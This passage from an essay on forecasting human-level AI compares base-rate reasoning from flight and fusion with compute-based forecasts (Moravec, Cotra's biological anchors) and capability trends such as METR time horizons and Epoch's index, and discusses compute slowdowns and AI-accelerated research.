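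Cayley already understood that he lacked a light enough engine. Petrol engines light enough for a vehicle appeared in the 1880s, designed for road transport. Counting failures only from 1885 gives 18 by 1903, and a 1 in 20 chance of success in the next year instead of 1 in 106. This resembles AI as Moravec saw it, since the graphics processors that trained AlexNet were also built for another market. But early aircraft also lacked good controls. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's enormous steam-driven machine lifted off its rails and crashed because he had no good way to control it. The Wrights succeeded by working on control first, with gliders, and only then adding an engine. AI similarly needed ideas such as backpropagation as well as faster chips.

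Controlled nuclear fusion supports the other side. Physicists have worked on it since the early 1950s, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. The standard measure of performance, which combines the density, temperature and confinement of the hot fuel, rose more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. In 1997 a European machine produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Progress then slowed for about two decades because each step needed a larger and more expensive machine. After about 75 years without success, Laplace's rule gives a median further wait of 76 years, though an engineer who knows of the recent private investment in fusion would probably expect a shorter one.

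Some goals that people pursued for centuries were impossible from the start, such as alchemists' attempts to turn lead into gold by chemical means. Davidson accounts for this by assigning an initial probability that the goal is impossible, which rises with each failure. If that probability is 20% in 1956, it rises to 23% by 2020 for someone who put the chance of success on the first trial at 1 in 300, and to 67% for someone who put it at 1 in 10. Unlike the alchemists' goal, general intelligence is known to be physically possible because human brains have it, just as birds showed that flight was possible and the Sun shows that fusion is.

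Conjectures have the best data but resemble AI least. A conjecture has a definite answer, costs little to work on, and yields nothing useful until somebody proves it. AI research needs expensive equipment, but companies sell its partial results, so success in one year can pay for more attempts in the next. Fusion research has had nothing to sell and has depended on government funding. Flight is closer to AI because the availability of cheap engines changed what inventors could try, though the Wrights needed very little money and human-level AI may need a great deal.

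Fusion is the better warning about what happens when the next step costs more than anyone will pay. AI would come to resemble fusion if growth in compute slowed from its recent pace before the goal was in reach.

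## Do trends in computing and performance forecast better than the calendar?

Forecasters can extrapolate compute directly. One method is to estimate how much computing human-level AI needs, project when that much will be affordable, and forecast that it will arrive that year. A newer method is to extrapolate scores on tests of what AI systems can do. Both use a quantity that should be more closely related to AI progress than the passage of time is, but both still assume that past trends will continue.

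### From the retina to the brain

In 1998, Moravec used a three-step calculation to estimate the brain's computing power in computer instructions. He based it on the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs do similar work.

1. A human retina looks for edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each point, so keeping up with the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
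3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

Ten years earlier, in *The Universal Robot*, Moravec had also estimated the retina at a billion operations a second, but his estimate for the whole brain was smaller, at ten trillion, or 10 million MIPS. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and later by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

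In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec projected the falling price of computing forward. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. Later writers often simplify this forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, lists him as predicting human-level AI for 2010, although he gave that date only for the hardware. By 1998 he had raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold, but prices had also fallen faster than he expected, so he still thought home computers would reach it before 2030.

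The date depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. A typical AI program had 500 MIPS in 1998 and needed between 17 and 18 doublings to reach Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. Computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. Those rates give dates of 2033, 2024 and 2016. If the brain needs ten times as much as Moravec thought, the date is only three to seven years later. In Hanson's method, a small disagreement about the fraction covered could move the date by centuries.

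The hardware arrived roughly on time, but without a program that could do a person's job. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and got more than ten trillion operations a second. Nvidia's most powerful graphics card for home computers in 2025 performs about 100 trillion simple operations a second and had a list price of $2,000.

Training was part of what was missing. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots. In a year, such a computer would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI puts the largest training run of 2023 at around 10^25 FLOP, so AI companies have already passed that figure. The resulting systems wrote fluently but could not do most jobs unaided. Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware was good. He also expected humanlike robots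 to appear in the 2020s, which leaves about three years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based her calculation on training in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as a system whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and asked how much computation had "trained" it. Nobody knows what should count as the brain's training, so she used six answers, or anchors, which Epoch AI summarized in 2022.

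The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the amount done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, assuming about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the brainpower of a roundworm. The genome anchor assumes the system has as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The other three anchors assume a neural network that does as much computation as a brain for each second of experience. They differ in the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it. The horizon is a few seconds for predicting the next word in a text, and might be years for running a business. The short horizon ranges from one second to 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long from 12 days to 32 years.

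The last two columns of the table show when each requirement would be met if effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew at a constant rate. This simplified calculation starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Compute needed (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Year reached at 3.6 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
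| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The largest requirement is ten trillion times the smallest, yet the dates in the faster column all fall within twelve years of one another, so the growth rate matters more than the choice of anchor.

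Cotra's own dates were later than the slower column because she expected growth to level off. She assumed that companies would never spend more than 1% of the largest economy's output on one training run, and that computing would stop getting cheaper once it was a million times cheaper. Her model gave an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she chose 2050 as her median.

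### Which input was wrong

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's inputs with later data. She had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with a factor of 3.6 from compute alone and 3.0 from better algorithms. She was close on spending and the price of chips. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year.

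She based that figure mainly on the 44-fold gain on ImageNet that Davidson also used, then lowered it further because she thought broad abilities would be harder to improve than narrow ones. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Davidson had built a more elaborate model on hers, with a median of 2043. When another forecaster put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030.

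Other people's forecasts of the inputs to Cotra's model did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included questions on the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. Feeding the superforecasters' answers into her model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with her 46% by 2050. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, found that some of the tournament's forecasts already looked wrong in 2023, although they were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. By then, Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

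The blogger Nostalgebraist called Cotra's report a wrapper around the assumption that chips will keep improving, since with enough growth any requirement is eventually met. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make them irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such method has appeared and that the anchors hardly affected the answer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that Cotra was overconfident because she used single values for growth rates that were uncertain and could change. His criticism has held up better, since her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

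In 2023, Epoch AI tried to make a forecast without using the brain as a reference. Its model estimates how much compute it takes to train a system whose output a judge could not distinguish from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper. Combined with trends in spending, chips and algorithms, this estimate gave a median date of 2029 for such a system and a 57% chance of one by 2030. Several parameters came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, who called the estimate of the judge's skill perhaps the most subjective. They also warned that the result was not their considered opinion.

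### How fast compute and algorithms have improved

By Epoch AI's count, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022, or almost sevenfold a year. It grew much more slowly before 2010. Growth since 2020, estimated at 3.6 times a year, appears slower than in the previous decade, though the two figures come from different calculations.

Companies are still increasing their spending quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which lists findings up to December 2026, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

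Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure, because the answer depends on the task and the models compared. The ImageNet result implies a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three to four times a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls as more efficient models appear. Part of the gain comes from comparing efficient newcomers with models such as Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. Matching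 a known result with less compute is also easier than producing a new one, so the lower estimates are the better guide to progress at the frontier. Even the difference between 3 and 4 times a year compounds to a factor of almost 18 over a decade.

### METR's time horizon

Compute is only an input, and forecasters who distrust the anchors would rather extrapolate what AI systems can do. The most widely used measure is the time horizon from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and times skilled people doing them or estimates how long they would take. It then has an AI system attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates the human time to the system's chance of success. A simple form of the curve is:

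```
chance of success  =  1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)
```

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the system's working time, which is often much shorter.

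According to the website Globaia, the best model's time horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts it at three and a half. METR's table of January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

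METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its current collection contains few tasks that long, and a strong system succeeds at most of the shorter ones. The task length at which the system's chance of success falls to one half is therefore near or beyond the longest tasks in the collection, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. Adding longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

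The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Most jobs include work that is hard to check, and much of it depends on knowing a particular organization, so a system with a one-month horizon could not necessarily replace an employee for a month.

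### Epoch's index and the break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which resembles the scoring of an IQ test. The method gives each AI model a single ability value, and gives each test a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. It chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A new model can then be compared with an old one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the two. The calculation uses no dates, so it does not assume any particular speed of progress.

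The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has the same faults as the tests it is based on, including that companies can train models to do well on them, and it doesn't measure abilities that nobody tests.

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the index's launch, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the horizon would have doubled about every seven and a half months before April 2024 and every four months afterwards, which agrees with METR's figures. Both measures rely on tests that AI companies care about, so a change in what the companies train for could raise both, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

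Epoch AI also checked whether the acceleration was real by fitting several curves to part of the record and seeing how well each predicted the rest. On three of four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines generally fit best, and the break between them came at roughly the same time as the first reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

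A line fitted in early 2024 would have underestimated later progress. The best models scored about 130 at the time, and at 8 points a year they would have reached about 143 by November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, by Epoch AI's figures, and OpenAI's o1 had reached 142 eleven months earlier, so the forecast was almost a year late. The 11-point gap corresponds to underestimating METR's horizon more than fourfold.

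### The same test for trends as for the calendar

Forecasts from trends fail if the pace changes, as does the argument from slow progress. Someone in 2009 who extrapolated the size of the largest training runs would have missed the acceleration that began around 2010. Someone in 1960 who correctly extrapolated the price of computing would have overestimated progress in AI, because the computers that AI researchers used stayed near 1 MIPS for thirty years.

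Trends still have an advantage over counting years, because forecasts based on them can be tested long before human-level AI arrives. Cotra's forecast implied a rate of progress in algorithms, and within six years other researchers had measured the rate and found that the implied one was wrong. A forecast from Laplace's rule can't be shown wrong until human-level AI arrives, except by the fact that its predicted date keeps moving back.

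The errors in trend forecasts have also been smaller so far. Cotra's median may turn out to be ten or twenty years too late, while Hanson's method gave a date almost four centuries ahead. But this comparison is provisional because human-level AI has not arrived. If it needs something that neither compute nor test scores measure, the short forecasts could be the ones that are badly wrong.

Even people who know these trends well misjudge them over a single year. Cotra reviewed her predictions for 2025 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She made new predictions in January 2026, and by March she thought those for software engineering were already "much too conservative" (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

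### What happens if compute slows

*METR Time Horizons* points out that a time horizon that doubles every three and a half months grows about tenfold a year, and that at least one of three things must then be true: AI reaches human level in the late 2020s, the fast pace is temporary, or systems can reach the top of these tests without being generally intelligent.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a temporary pace would mean. They assumed that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that algorithms improve as companies spend more compute on experiments. In their estimates, a tenfold increase in training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. In terms of growth rates, the model is:

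```
growth of horizon     =  0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)
growth of algorithms  =  0.95 × growth of experimental compute
```

If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows at about 0.89 times that rate (0.454 × 1.95). At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If the growth rate of both halves, the horizon's growth rate also halves.

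They tested the first line on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. One common slope explained 91% of the variation, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. It explained 95% after a correction for the amount of training data. They tested only two families and do not consider the evidence decisive.

They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, a system would reach a 50% chance of completing a one-month task in 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. Reaching an 80% chance is delayed by about seven years, because more of the wait for a later milestone falls in the slow period.

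The 2029 date assumes a doubling time of seven months, and recent systems have been ahead of that trend. Starting from 17 hours in April 2026, a month of work (167 hours) is a little over three doublings away, which gives May 2027 if each doubling takes four months and March 2028 if each takes seven. If METR's uncertain estimate for April is about right, systems could reach month-long tasks before the slowdown has much effect, and the slowdown would mainly delay longer or more reliable work.

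In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He had argued that reinforcement learning brought quick gains while it used only a small share of training compute, because companies could multiply that share cheaply. In his view, once reinforcement learning takes up much of the budget, scaling it further costs as much as any other increase in compute.

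### High scores without general intelligence

Yann LeCun, whose neural networks read cheques in the 1990s, has the best claim to have been right about them early, but he rejects the extrapolation. Alliancy, a French business magazine, reported in September 2026 that he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, largely by watching it, and to plan by predicting the results of their actions. Marcus agrees that something essential is missing, and in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's Astra had reached general intelligence.

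If either is right, the lines on the charts could keep rising without showing how far away human-level AI is. A test on ordinary work gives them some support. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top models on its index. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

But when critics have said that a new idea was needed, researchers have often found one within the existing approach. Reasoning models were one example, and they made the trend steeper. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the next idea needed will come from extending language models or from a rival programme, and that cannot be determined from the trends.

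### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI systems will do enough of the research to change the trend. AI companies say this is beginning. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an automated "research intern" that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

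The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much it speeds up research. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, she works at most twice as fast, and she may still have to wait for experiments. Measuring progress directly is more informative. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic. Globaia summarizes it as finding that progress at the company had about doubled. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it includes newer models that the company had not released. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

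The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which has risen faster lately than Epoch AI's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other multi-step tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's, because programming ability matters more for speeding up research. But AI companies also have the most reason to train their models on programming, so an index weighted towards it will overstate general progress.

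How long a speed-up lasts depends on how research responds to more labour, the production function Hanson wanted in 1998. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI in which labour accounts for about 67% of the input to research on algorithms and experimental compute for the rest. With their figure of 0.95, permanently doubling research labour would eventually make algorithms 2^(0.95 × 0.67), or about 1.55, times as efficient. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that gain equals about five months of progress. Progress would then return to its old speed unless labour kept growing.

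AI could make research labour grow by itself, since better algorithms let a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips. If the number of copies rises in proportion to efficiency, an exponent above 1 means that each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates without new chips. Here the exponent is 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64, so each improvement leads to a smaller one, and faster progress still requires more compute. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the copies also become better researchers. The estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so they may not apply to a company where AI does a quarter of it.

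The Redwood Research post raised its author's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a little under 30%. He described the new figure as unstable, and it still leaves a chance of more than 70% that people will be doing part of the work in 2029.
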